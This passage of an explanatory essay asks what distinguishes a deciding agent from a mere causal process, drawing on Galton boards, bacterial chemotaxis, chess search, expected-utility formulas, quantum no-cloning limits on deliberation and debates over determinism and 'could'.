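# What Distinguishes a Decision-Making Agent from a Mere Causal Process

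## What is the difference between choosing and merely being caused?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. A person who steps off a kerb acts. If a gust of wind blows the same person off it, the body follows much the same path, but nobody would say the person did it. Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about what the capacity consists in. According to Quanta Magazine's essay *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the term has no settled definition in biology, and some biologists refuse to apply it to any organism except humans.

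Choices are events in the physical world. People are made of the same kinds of matter as rivers and stones, and on a widely shared view that matter follows the same laws in all of them. If so, choosing a route has causes, just as drifting along one does. Any difference between the two must lie in the kinds of causes involved or in how they are organized.

### Seven cases

In a Galton board, a chip falls through an upright board of pegs, goes left or right at each, and lands in a slot at the bottom. In the traditional version, the two directions are equally probable at every peg (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Plinko, a game on *The Price Is Right*, uses the same device, and Big Think notes that contestants who hit the top prize often try to repeat the exact drop. This is hard to do because tiny differences in starting position eventually lead to very different trajectories. Wolfram Science illustrates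 this with the paths of four idealised balls whose starting positions differ by one part in a thousand.

A river runs downhill to the sea. If a logjam blocks it, the water may erode a bank and open a new channel.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm again.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar in roughly straight "runs", separated by "tumbles" that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives average durations of about a second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble. The cell is too small to sense a chemical slope directly. Instead, as Bains, Baggaley and Croze explain in *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* (2025), it compares concentrations over time, with a memory of a few seconds, and on average runs for longer when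 the concentration has been rising. The result is a random walk biased towards the food. Because the cell relies on changes over time, it registers a shallower slope than the real one if the concentration is falling everywhere while it swims up the slope.

A classic chess program lists the legal moves, works out the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the results, and plays the move that leads to the best position.

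A rat turns left at a fork in a maze it has run before. The turn looks the same whether the rat is repeating a move that has led to food in the past or using some knowledge of where each arm leads.

The last case, from *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025), is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The person checks the forecast and the bus times and pictures how each journey might go. Walking gives exercise but risks wet books, while the bus keeps them dry but may be late. The person weighs these outcomes and sets off.

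Most people would readily say that the commuter chooses and the chip does not, but it is harder to say why. All seven cause things. The chip knocks against pegs, the river moves soil, and the thermostat warms a room. All seven also end up somewhere, and the river does so more reliably than many commuters. Unpredictability doesn't explain the difference either, since the chip is as hard to predict as anything on the list and has the weakest claim to be deciding anything.

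### The broad sense and the narrow sense

Part of the trouble is that the word has a very wide use and a much tighter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* separates them. In the broad sense, whenever things enter into causal relationships they act on each other, as acid acts on metal, and agents are virtually everywhere. In the narrow sense, agency is the performance of intentional actions. This second usage goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and in recent philosophy it owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their view, a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done one thing, which was intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". It counts as an action because at least one description of the first kind is true of it. (Davidson added that the person's desires and beliefs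 must cause the movement in the right way, which is the causal theory of action.)

The broad sense of "agent" is too broad to use here. It makes the chip an agent with respect to the peg and the peg an agent with respect to the chip, so it cannot separate agents from mere causes. The narrow sense picks out the clearest instances, above all the commuter. As a definition, though, it would rule out the bacterium and the thermostat before anyone had examined them, and some researchers want a looser notion so that they can include cells. *Mind Everywhere*, for example, defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and allows that a cell or a social group might be one.

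The question here is how doing something differs from having something happen to one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adopts a version of this contrast from McGregor, who distinguished an act, which an agent performs, from a mere happening, which occurs for purely mechanical reasons. This wording is risky because, if brains are mechanisms too, everything a person does also occurs for mechanical reasons, and nothing counts as an act.

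### The sceptic

Some people accept that result, or something close to it. In *Decisions, Decisions*, on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy holds that "decisions" take place at every level from electrons to ants, and on fundamentally the same basis. He places electrons, storms, microbes and humans on a single scale of complexity. In his view, we can say that all of them decide or that none of them is free to decide, but we can't draw a line partway up the scale.

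Murphy's examples make simple things look clever and clever things look simple. In a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, three balls released at one end send three out at the other, as if the device could count. Conservation of energy and momentum together allow no other result. His example of a clever thing that looks simple is a dormant seed or spore, whose metabolism has stopped. Murphy imagines a nutrient molecule fitting a receptor on the surface, which opens a channel and sets the cell going again. Coming back to life is about as important a "decision" as an organism ever makes, but in this picture a molecule binding to a receptor is enough to trigger it.

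Arthur Schopenhauer made a similar case in his prize essay on the freedom of the will, which Janaway (2012) discusses at length in *Necessity, responsibility and character*. Schopenhauer imagines a man in the street at six in the evening who tells himself that he could take a walk, go to the club, climb the tower to see the sunset, or run off into the world and never return, and that he is going home to his wife of his own free will. He compares the man to water in a pond thinking that it could rise in waves, pour down a waterfall or boil away, and that it freely stays calm. Water does those things when, and only when, the right causes are present, and Schopenhauer thought the same was true of the man.

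A feeling of freedom, however vivid, cannot be what separates the commuter from the chip, because something that is merely caused to move could have that feeling too. In *Letter 62 (58) Spinoza to G. H. Schaller* (1674), Spinoza asked his reader to imagine a stone in flight that became aware of its own effort to keep moving. It would know of the effort but not of the push that started it, so it would believe that it moved only because it wished to.

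These arguments show that causation runs without a break from water to people, but not that it takes the same form in both. Schopenhauer thought that it does not. As Janaway sets out, he distinguished plain cause and effect, the response of plants and animals to stimuli, and action on motives, which he described as causality that passes through cognition. The man goes through his list of options, and doing so may be one of the causes of his walking home. The water's list exists only in Schopenhauer's essay. Nothing in the pond corresponds to the waterfall, and the pond would lie just as still if nobody had ever thought of waterfalls. Janaway adds that the man's wife would hold him responsible for disappearing into the wide world but not for falling off the tower in a strong wind, although both events, on Schopenhauer's view, are equally necessary.

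Murphy, too, makes a concession: he suggests that an ant's decisions differ from an electron's because they involve feedback in a closed loop. The ant's responses affect whether it survives and reproduces, and selection has shaped them accordingly, whereas a hurricane that veers does nothing to bring about more hurricanes. He then looks for loops among lifeless things and finds some that come close, such as a spit of sand that alters the currents so that they maintain and extend it, or the river itself, which remains a river by cutting a new channel. The concession is real, but it gives odd results as a general account. The chess program compares alternatives, yet its existence does not depend on its moves in the way the ant's does, so this account would group it with the hurricane.

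A good reply to the sceptic therefore has to find a difference in organisation among things that all obey the same laws. We must be able to check for that difference in a new case without first deciding whether the case is an agent. The difference should also explain something. Calling the commuter an agent should tell us more about what the commuter will do when the forecast changes than we could say of the chip when someone moves a peg. Otherwise, Murphy could reasonably dismiss the distinction. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) illustrates the form such a reply can take. It distinguishes agency from physical interaction in general by the way a system organises the information it gets from its surroundings. A very complex system that never interacts with its environment fails this test, and so does one that interacts constantly but has no suitable internal structure.

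### Policies, models and reactions

Stating such differences exactly takes a little vocabulary. A *policy* is the rule that takes a system from its situation to what it does, whatever mechanism realises the rule. The thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat on below the set point, heat off otherwise. The bacterium's is not much longer. In the model that Bains and colleagues use, the cell tumbles at the rate

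λ = λ₀e^(−Δ)

where λ₀ is its ordinary rate and Δ is a weighted sum of the concentrations it has met in the last few seconds. The weights cancel out when the concentration has been steady, so Δ is then zero and the cell tumbles at its ordinary rate. When the concentration has been rising, Δ is positive, tumbles become rarer and runs become longer. Having a policy is no evidence of choosing. One could write a policy for the chip, with its position, speed and spin as the situation and "left" or "right" as the output.

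In a *reactive system*, the present input and state trigger a response without any comparison of options. The thermostat is the textbook example. The bacterium seems to be another, since its short memory is part of its present state and nothing in the formula above represents a swim it might take but doesn't.

A *world model* is an internal structure from which a system can derive what would happen under different actions. The chess program has one, made up of the position and the rules of the game, and the commuter has a rough one. Adlam and colleagues define the term a little more loosely, as an internal representation of the external world and of one's own place in it, so some borderline cases qualify. They mention a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been to avoid cleaning the same spot twice. That record represents the room, but unless the machine can also use it to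 work out what would happen if it turned left rather than right, it is still a reactive system with memory and has no world model in the stricter sense.

### Where agency lies, and who decides

People who agree that the commuter differs from the chip still disagree about where the difference lies. Some hold that agency depends on the internal process that produces behaviour, so the two ways a rat might come to turn left are different even if the movements are identical. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes this point against accounts that start from what a system can do. It argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone makes behaviour the mark of agency by default, even though behaviour can easily mislead about the internal process. Others reply, with some justification, that behaviour is usually the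 only evidence available, and that a system which reliably does the right thing in every circumstance has whatever matters about agency. The clearest version of the internal view appeals to a choice process, in which a system represents several options, evaluates their results and brings about the best.

Another disagreement is whether agency is a fact about the system or depends on who is describing it and for what purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists think it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires only to something with the appropriate internal states, while instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think it is right when doing so yields successful predictions. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that every verdict about agency depends on a frame,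 meaning prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, depending on what counts as adapting, a thermostat can correctly be called adaptive because its output changes with the temperature, or fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input.

The two disagreements are independent. Someone who locates agency in behaviour can still regard it as a plain fact, since anyone with a thermometer can measure whether a room returns to 20 degrees after a window has been open. Someone who locates it in an inner process can concede that what counts as "inner" depends on where one draws the boundary.

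### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers test whether a proposed condition for agency is *necessary*, meaning that nothing can be an agent without it, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that whatever meets it is an agent. Having effects is presumably necessary, because something that never made any difference to anything could not act. It is not sufficient, because the river has effects and is not an agent. Comparing two journeys and taking the better one because it is better, as the commuter does, is sufficient on almost any view, but it is not necessary if the bacterium is an agent.

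An agent that lacks a condition is a counterexample to the claim that the condition is necessary for agency, and a non-agent that has it is a counterexample to the claim that it is sufficient. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* summarises the psychologist Alan Leslie's theory that agents have an internal source of energy with which they act on the world, as well as goals and a sensitivity to information. The energy source separates the bacterium from the chip, which gravity pulls down the board. It is not sufficient by itself, because a clockwork mouse is not an agent, yet it carries its energy in a spring and runs across the floor until it hits a wall. Adlam and colleagues propose only necessary conditions. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the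 action with the best expected result. A bacterium that is an agent but does none of this would be a counterexample. Adlam and colleagues can answer that they are describing the deliberative agency that people show in everyday decisions, and that other fields may need other concepts.

Whether there is such a counterexample depends on whether bacteria are agents, which nobody can take for granted. Among the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that all living organisms can be genuine causes of what they do. The philosopher James DiFrisco regards agency as a psychological concept that suits people, and thinks biologists risk error when they apply it to the rest of life. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is very often a fancy synonym for the flexible behaviour biologists have always known about. A case can refute a criterion only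 if we are surer of the case than of the criterion. We are that sure that the chip is not an agent and that the commuter is, so a criterion that implies otherwise has failed. A criterion that gives a surprising answer about the bacterium or the thermostat may instead show that our expectations were wrong.

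## What does it take to look ahead, score the options and choose?

If agency lies in the process that produces behaviour, the obvious candidate for that process is the one the commuter goes through. It has four parts:

1. The system represents at least two actions.
2. It has a world model that yields a result for each action.
3. It gives each result a score.
4. Comparing the scores causes it to carry out the action whose result scores best.

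The system has to represent the actions it could take, work out what would happen if it took each one, and use those predictions to decide what it should do.

Choosing requires every part of this process. A computer that forecasts the weather runs an excellent model, but the model includes none of the computer's own actions, so the forecast gives it nothing to decide. Someone who daydreams about two holidays without caring which is better has options and results but no scores. A spectator at a chess match can go through the moves and settle on the best one, but that choice doesn't determine what the player does. The planning must also cause the action. If the commuter decides to take the bus but a crowd sweeps them aboard before they have taken a step, they end up on the bus as planned, but not because of the plan.

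The scores must also depend on what the actions would do in the world. A programmer could pick two arbitrary actions, assign 7 to one and 3 to the other, and build a machine that does whichever has the higher number. That machine has options and acts on scores, but it has no model, since the scores would stay the same wherever the actions led.

### Three versions

The artificial intelligence researcher Gary Drescher calls a system that looks ahead, scores its options and chooses a *choice machine*. He contrasts it with a *situation-action machine*, which follows rules such as "in situation X, do A". The thermostat is a situation-action machine with two rules. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason magazine interview about his book *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in their wallet. When an important decision comes up, the person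 finds the rule that fits and obeys it without knowing why it is there.

In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), Drescher describes a simulated creature with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that a step to the right would get it the fruit and a step to the left would take it over the edge. Since it values the fruit and disvalues the fall, it goes right. Part of the reason it doesn't step left is that it worked out where that step would lead. A situation-action machine with the rule "if there is fruit on the right, go right" would take the same step. But if the fruit turns out to be poisonous, that machine needs a new rule for every situation in which fruit turns up, while the choice machine needs only one new score.

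A pioneer of artificial intelligence, McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, put the idea into two formulas. Lightly tidied, they are:

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Result(a, s) is the situation that comes about if the actor does a in situation s. The upper formula picks an action by comparing two such situations, and the lower one specifies that the actor does it. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers to be richer and would have two million dollars after one action and one million after another, so he takes the two million. McCarthy was interested in the fact that Result covers both actions without specifying which will occur. A process that has only one course can therefore contain a theory in which several actions are open. The process can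 compare rough sketches of situations rather than complete states of the world, as the commuter does when imagining wet books but not every raindrop.

McCarthy's account distinguishes choices from reflexes that look the same from outside. An animal that blinks protects its eye without comparing options. It would be choosing if it weighed what it might gain by pushing through some bushes against the danger to its eyes.

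John needs only a preference for one result over another. That is enough when each action has one sure result, but a ranking cannot settle what to do when there is only a chance of rain, because then it matters how much worse a soaking is than a dry walk. For this reason Adlam and colleagues introduce their three conditions with the usual formula of decision theory, in which an agent gives each action i an expected utility:

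E_i = Σ_j p_ij U_ij

Here p_ij is the probability that action i leads to outcome j, and U_ij is the utility of that outcome, a number for how much the agent likes or dislikes it. In their example the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts −10 and exercise counts +5. A wet walk is then worth −5 and a dry one +5, so the expected utility of walking is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

If the commuter cares only about getting exercise and staying dry, the bus scores 0 because it brings neither exercise nor a soaking, so the commuter should take it. If the chance of rain were 0.2, walking would score +3 and be the better choice. The better choice switches when the chance of rain is 0.5, so we can use the formula to predict what the commuter will do when the forecast changes.

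### A model in the head

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, had proposed decades earlier that brains contain such models. He died at 31, before he could work the idea out in detail (Williams, 2017). In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) begins with an engineer who predicts whether a bridge will hold. The engineer translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to further ones, and translates the answer back into a claim about the bridge. Without building the bridge, the engineer gets much the same result as if someone had built it and sent a train over it.

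Machines can do this too. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the water at a port. It counts as a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because the relations between its parts match the relations in the tide, at least in the respects that matter for the prediction. Craik's other example is the liner *Queen Mary*, whose designers tested a model in a tank because experimenting with full-sized liners would have been too expensive. He thought that nervous systems also model the world because trying an alternative on a small scale takes fewer resources.

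The tide predictor chooses nothing, however good its predictions. In Craik's account, an organism can use its small-scale model to choose because the model is "of external reality and of its own possible actions". The organism can therefore try out alternatives, conclude which is best and react to a danger before meeting it. This account outlines all four parts of the process, but Craik offered it as a hypothesis and admitted that the evidence from the anatomy and electrical activity of the brain was scanty.

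### Looking one step further

How far ahead a system looks can reverse its choice. Suppose going left brings 1 point now and nothing afterwards, while going right brings nothing now but leads to a fork where one branch is worth 3 and the other −2. A system that scores only the next step compares 1 with 0 and goes left. A system that looks two steps ahead works backwards from the end. At the fork it would take the branch worth 3, so going right is worth 0 + 3 = 3. Going left is worth only 1 + 0 = 1, so the system goes right.

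That 3 depends on a prediction about what the system itself will do later. If a coin toss decided what happened at the fork, going right would be worth only 0.5, the average of 3 and −2, and going left would be better. If an opponent decided, the system should expect the −2. In chess an opponent chooses the replies, so Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used the *minimax* principle, under which the program assumes that its opponent will always make the reply that is worst for it.

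Looking further ahead soon becomes impossible. With thirty moves available at each turn, two moves by each player make 810,000 lines of play, and Wagner, in a report on chess programs, estimates the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰. Shannon proposed stopping the search early and estimating how good each resulting position is. His function f(P) scores a position P from features that a program can read off the board. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for features such as badly placed pawns and freedom of movement. The king counts 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

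A heuristic evaluation of this kind can replace the second step of lookahead in the small example. The system simulates going right to the fork and, without examining either branch, scores the fork 2 because similar forks have usually turned out well. Going right then scores 2 and going left scores 1, so the system correctly chooses right after looking only one step ahead. The fork is actually worth 3, but any estimate above 1 would have led to the same choice, while an estimate of 0.5 would have sent the system left.

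A good estimate can greatly reduce the amount of search needed. When the computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, while a human examines about two (Schaeffer, 2001). Both players looked ahead, so the amount of search probably isn't what makes something a chooser.

Because it stops early, every practical choice process also ends in something like a reflex. At the last position it reaches, the chess program applies a fixed formula and looks no further. A choice process therefore contains a reactive system. Unlike the thermostat, this system reacts to positions that may never occur, and the program compares the results of several such reactions to choose one move.

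### The chip, the river and a cleverer thermostat

A chip that falls through ten rows of pegs can go left or right at each row, so it takes one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Chips pile up in the middle because 252 of those sequences end in the middle slot and only one ends at the far left. But no chip goes left because of where going right would have led. Nothing in the chip represents the other 1,023 sequences, unless an observer is allowed to read them into the jostling of its molecules. A chess program that examines 1,024 lines of play does represent the lines it rejects in its memory, and if an engineer raised the score of a rejected move far enough, the program would play it.

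The river is a harder case because, when a logjam blocks it, water may spill over in several places, and the steepest new course may deepen until it carries the whole flow. This looks rather like trying out alternatives and keeping the best. Craik argued that thought supplies small-scale models that take few resources, then looked for the same thing in inorganic nature and found very few examples. He thought the nearest was the first trickle from a mountain spring, which reaches the sea and smooths a little channel for the greater volume of water behind it.

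But lookahead in the strict sense requires the trial to take place somewhere other than where the action would, so that a bad option affects the world only through the decision to avoid it. The commuter who pictures a wet walk and rejects it is still at home with dry books. The trickle tries a channel by flowing down it, which deepens the channel slightly, and if the route ends in a hollow, the water ends up there. Someone who tries five keys in a lock until one turns is also experimenting on the world rather than looking ahead. They would be looking ahead if they first compared the shapes of the keys with the keyhole.

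The ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the definition because it has nothing to compare, but a small change would fix that. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20. A new device predicts that an hour with the heating on would bring the room to 19 degrees and an hour with it off would bring it to 17. It scores each prediction by its distance from the target and turns the heating on because 1 is less than 3. This device meets all four parts of the definition, yet it does the same thing the old thermostat would have done.

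Few people would call the new thermostat an agent on that account. McCarthy might not have objected, since he thought it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system with this kind of free will, and he counted the usual program for noughts and crosses as one that considers choices. Adlam and colleagues can avoid the conclusion because they offer their conditions only as necessary ones. Anyone who treats the choice process as *sufficient* for agency has to count the new thermostat as an agent or say how rich the model and the list of options must be. No version here gives a figure for that.

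### Why deliberation needs copies

To compare two options, the commuter has to start from the same picture of the morning twice, adding a walk the first time and a bus ride the second. Adlam and colleagues argue that this is a kind of copying, and that it limits which physical systems can be agents. On their account, an agent copies information from its surroundings into a world model, then copies the model once for each action it is considering. Uncertainty requires more copies, since a walk in the rain and a walk in the dry need one each.

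People don't notice this copying in everyday life because reading ordinary stored information leaves it intact. For example, a computer that stores California's population can use the figure to estimate the state's energy consumption, then use it again to estimate the state's banana consumption.

Quantum information is different. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, may be in a state written |0⟩, in a state written |1⟩, or in a *superposition* of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β give the share of each. Suppose that a machine copies |0⟩ perfectly and |1⟩ perfectly. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat a superposition as the corresponding combination of what it does to the parts. It therefore produces

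α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies of the original would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + βα|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These agree only when α or β is zero. Hence the *no-cloning theorem*: no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state.

Adlam and colleagues consider ways a purely quantum agent might get round this. It could move a state from its surroundings into its memory instead of copying it, but then the state it wanted to act on would no longer be in the surroundings. It could also use imperfect copies. Physicists measure a copy's quality by its *fidelity*, the probability that it would pass a test for being the original. The best all-purpose method for turning one state into M equally good copies gives each a fidelity of (2M + 1)/(3M), which is 5/6 for two copies and 0.7 for ten. As the number of copies grows, the fidelity falls towards 2/3, compared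 with an average of 1/2 for a state picked at random. An agent that considers more options therefore needs more copies, and each copy is less accurate.

They then imagine surroundings full of identical states, which give the agent all the perfect copies it needs. The agent can now model its options, but it cannot reliably act on the best one. Because quantum operations are linear, an operation that selects correctly when the trial results are clear-cut must carry out a mixture of actions when the results are superpositions. In one worked case, the agent is trying to get a qubit into the state |0⟩ and can either leave it alone or flip it. Leaving it alone would give a fidelity of 0.75, but the circuit that tries both options and selects between them achieves only about 0.625.

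Commuters can still exist in a quantum world. The difficulty arises where there is no preferred basis, meaning no known set of distinct states that things in the surroundings reliably occupy. Large objects in constant contact with their environment do settle into such states, and states from a known set of this kind can be copied perfectly. Deliberation therefore needs classical resources, meaning information that remains intact when it is used. The river has no such resource for comparing channels, because water that has flowed down one is no longer available to test another.

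The argument also sharpens the contrast between deliberating and reacting. A purely quantum system could go once from an input to an output exactly, because this requires no copying. But it cannot compare several calculations that start from the same unknown state, since it would have to copy that state. Adlam and colleagues concede that the distinction is a matter of degree in the classical world, where copying is unrestricted.

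### From reflexes to utilities

Many computer scientists use "agent" for much simpler things. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe an agent as something that takes in percepts through sensors and acts on its environment through effectors. A rational agent does the right thing, which they define, as a first approximation, as whatever will make it most successful. They leave open how it arrives at the right thing, and there are several ways. Adlam and colleagues set out the ranking of these ways from a later edition of the book.

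| Kind of agent | What determines its action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Fixed rules and the present percept | A thermostat, or a robot vacuum that turns when it meets an obstacle |
| Model-based reflex | Fixed rules and a simple internal model | A robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been |
| Goal-based | Whether an action would achieve a given aim | A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time |
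| Utility-based | Which action has the highest expected utility | A robot taxi that balances time, cost and comfort |

(Russell and Norvig add a learning agent, which Adlam and colleagues leave aside.)

Under the proposal, agency in the deliberative sense begins with utility-based agents. The larger change, though, comes one level lower, between the vacuum that remembers the room and the taxi that works out where a route would take it. The line that Tom Murphy thought nobody could draw between electrons and people could go here, because above this point a system's predictions of what would happen help determine what it does. The taxi with a deadline is already above the line, even though its score is only a pass or a fail.

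### Do people choose like this?

People often choose without comparing options. A person who has to be on campus by nine may think of the bus, see that it will get there in time, and go. Cycling would have been cheaper and more pleasant, but it never came to mind. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for taking the first option that is good enough. This person resembles the goal-based taxi and, because they considered only one option, may not even meet the requirement of having two.

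The definition can be adapted to fit this case. The person still had a model, which predicted that the bus would reach the campus before nine, and a test that the result had to pass. If the bus had been running late, they would have gone on to think of something else. They didn't search for the best option, but searching takes time, so stopping early is often sensible. One could loosen the fourth part of the definition from "scores best" to "scores well enough", and let the second option be one that the system would have gone on to consider.

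Habit is harder to describe as looking ahead, scoring options and choosing. McCarthy thought that comparing consequences is too slow for many situations, and that training and practice often replace it with an automatic response. Someone who has walked to campus every day for ten years may set out without comparing anything. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, objected more broadly to theories that explain human activity as making and carrying out plans that resemble computer programs. He held that contingency is central to everyday life and that such theories treat improvisation as marginal. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a study of people using a machine built on the planning model, similarly objects to substituting plans for actions, and representations of a situation for the actual circumstances. A pedestrian in a crowd starts walking and deals with each gap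 as it comes, without plotting a course beforehand.

These criticisms apply more strongly to long, detailed plans than to a quick comparison of two routes to work. Adlam and colleagues grant that people seldom calculate and sometimes fail to do what they would rate best. They call the formula an unrealistic idealisation that still captures the approximate form of many important decisions, and they require only that an agent be *able* to do the best thing reliably, not that it always do so.

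That is a fair reply if the idealisation simplifies something real. A physicist may treat a pendulum's string as weightless, but the pendulum must still have a string. Likewise, the commuter's probabilities can be vague and the scores no more than a feeling of reluctance, as long as the prospect of rain counts against walking. We can test this by changing the forecast. If the commuter switches to the bus when rain becomes likely, because of what the walk would be like, the formula roughly describes a real process. If the commuter has walked to work for ten years and still walks after the radio forecasts a downpour at breakfast, the commuter probably made no comparison that morning for the formula to idealise.

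Some evidence suggests that having alternatives matters to the experience of acting. People tend to perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time when they take themselves to be the cause, and psychologists use this to measure the sense of agency. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kulakova and others in which that sense was strongest when participants had alternatives that led to distinct outcomes. But this is evidence only about the feeling of agency, which Spinoza's stone also had, so it doesn't show that agency itself requires alternatives.

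The habitual walker remains a problem for anyone who wants to explain every action by the choice process. This person walked without being moved by an outside force, and they can stop and think again if the road is flooded. Their capacity to deliberate when they need to may make them an agent, but it doesn't explain why this morning's walk, which involved no deliberation, was something they did.

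## If everything is determined, how can there be options to choose from?

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any one moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If determinism is true, a commuter who stops to compare walking with taking the bus, and then takes the bus, was never going to walk. Yet working out how the walk would go helped the commuter decide to take the bus. A choice process needs at least two options, so in a deterministic world every choice process involves considering at least one option that cannot happen.

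Drescher uses his creature between the fruit and the cliff to argue that an agent can really compare its options even if its choice is determined. The creature lives in a computer program that specifies how its world begins and how to calculate each moment from the one before. Anyone with a copy of the program could work out that the creature will step to the right. To do so, they would also have to work out the creature's own prediction that a step to the left would take it over the edge. The creature's comparison of the two steps is therefore part of what determines which one it takes.

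Drescher compares choice in a deterministic world to addition. The total of a column of figures is fixed before anyone adds it up, but a calculator still does the sum, and it displays the right total because it does. He also imagines a fatalist, who sees no point in doing anything in particular because nothing can change what is going to happen. The fatalist confuses "only one thing will happen" with "the same thing will happen whatever I do". A creature that reasoned like this would get less fruit than one that made choices, and would probably leave fewer descendants if natural selection operated in its world.

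The chip's slot is just as determined as the creature's step, but no comparison of options helped determine it. Drescher can therefore deny that the chip makes a decision without claiming that it is more determined than the creature.

Drescher's reply leaves a gap. The creature relies on a claim about what would happen if it stepped left, but it never steps left. Drescher calls this the "would be-if" relation and admits that a fully convincing case would need a theory of it, which he doesn't give.

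### "Could" as a label

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, a blog post on free will, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what state of the world corresponds to "there could have been four apples on the table". We can check that there are three apples by counting them. But the atoms of the table and apples seem to be in the same places whether or not there could have been four.

He finds an answer in early planning programs. A programmer gives such a program a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. One method, forward chaining, builds up a collection of states that the program has found a way to reach. If it has found a way from San Jose to San Francisco and a way from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once it adds the goal, it has a plan. Each state in the collection is in effect labeled "reachable", even though no one has made the trip yet. The actions themselves get this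 label by assumption. To work out that throwing a rock would break a window, a planner must first treat the throw as available, or it would have nothing to search.

On Yudkowsky's account, "I could" is how this label feels to the person whose brain applies it. It means roughly "I would get there by doing this, if I wanted to". Someone with no wish to die could therefore jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that they will. The "could" is about where jumping would lead, while the impossibility is about what this person's brain will ever choose. (The word has another use. People who say that they could have a heart attack at any time don't mean that they could have one whenever they liked.)

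A planner also cannot save effort by considering only the action it is going to take, because the comparison determines which action that is. The planner therefore has to suppose several outputs before it has one. All but one of these suppositions are false, but nothing in the planner identifies the true one until the comparison is over.

This fits McCarthy's account of deterministic free will, in which a process with only one possible course uses a theory of results that leaves several actions open. He also noticed that people often rule out obviously bad actions before comparing the rest. They may then say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't," where "could" refers to all the actions and "can't" to those that remain after the bad ones are ruled out.

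In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) had tried to define "can" from the outside. His test replaces the signals that one part of a system sends to the rest with signals chosen by the tester. The part can bring about whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about. He illustrates this with a small deterministic machine which, slightly simplified, has a counter that starts at 0 and adds up the signals it receives. At the first step, component A sends a 2 and component B sends nothing, so the counter goes to 2, and because it never goes down, it will never read 1. A could have made it read 1 by sending a 1 at the start, and McCarthy's motto for this position is "I can, but I won't". B could not have done so, because A's signal takes the counter past 1 whatever B does.

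Which options a person has depends on where we draw the boundary between the person and the rest of the world. If we draw it at the joints, they count as able to jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get them over it. If we draw it further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, they can't jump over the building, but they can ride a unicycle even if they have never learned how. If we draw it at an imagined "organ of will", they can't dial the president's private number, because they don't know it. If we kept narrowing the notion of what a person can do, they would be able to do only what they actually do. McCarthy thought that several of these notions were useful and that looking for a single best one was a mistake.

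By this test, the chip has options too, because the test ignores what is inside the part. If we replaced the chip's motion at each peg with a motion of our choosing, it could reach any slot on the board. To exclude the chip, McCarthy also has to consider what happens inside the part. He credits a chess program with a little free will because it compares its moves, and a car with none. Yudkowsky's account also excludes the chip, because the slots it "could have" reached are labels in the contestant's planning, and the chip does no planning.

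### Must a chooser believe that the future is open?

Several philosophers, including Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen, have held that someone who is wondering what to do must assume that nothing has yet determined what they will do. On this view, determinists hold contradictory beliefs while deciding what to order from a menu, because they believe that everything is determined but assume that their order is not.

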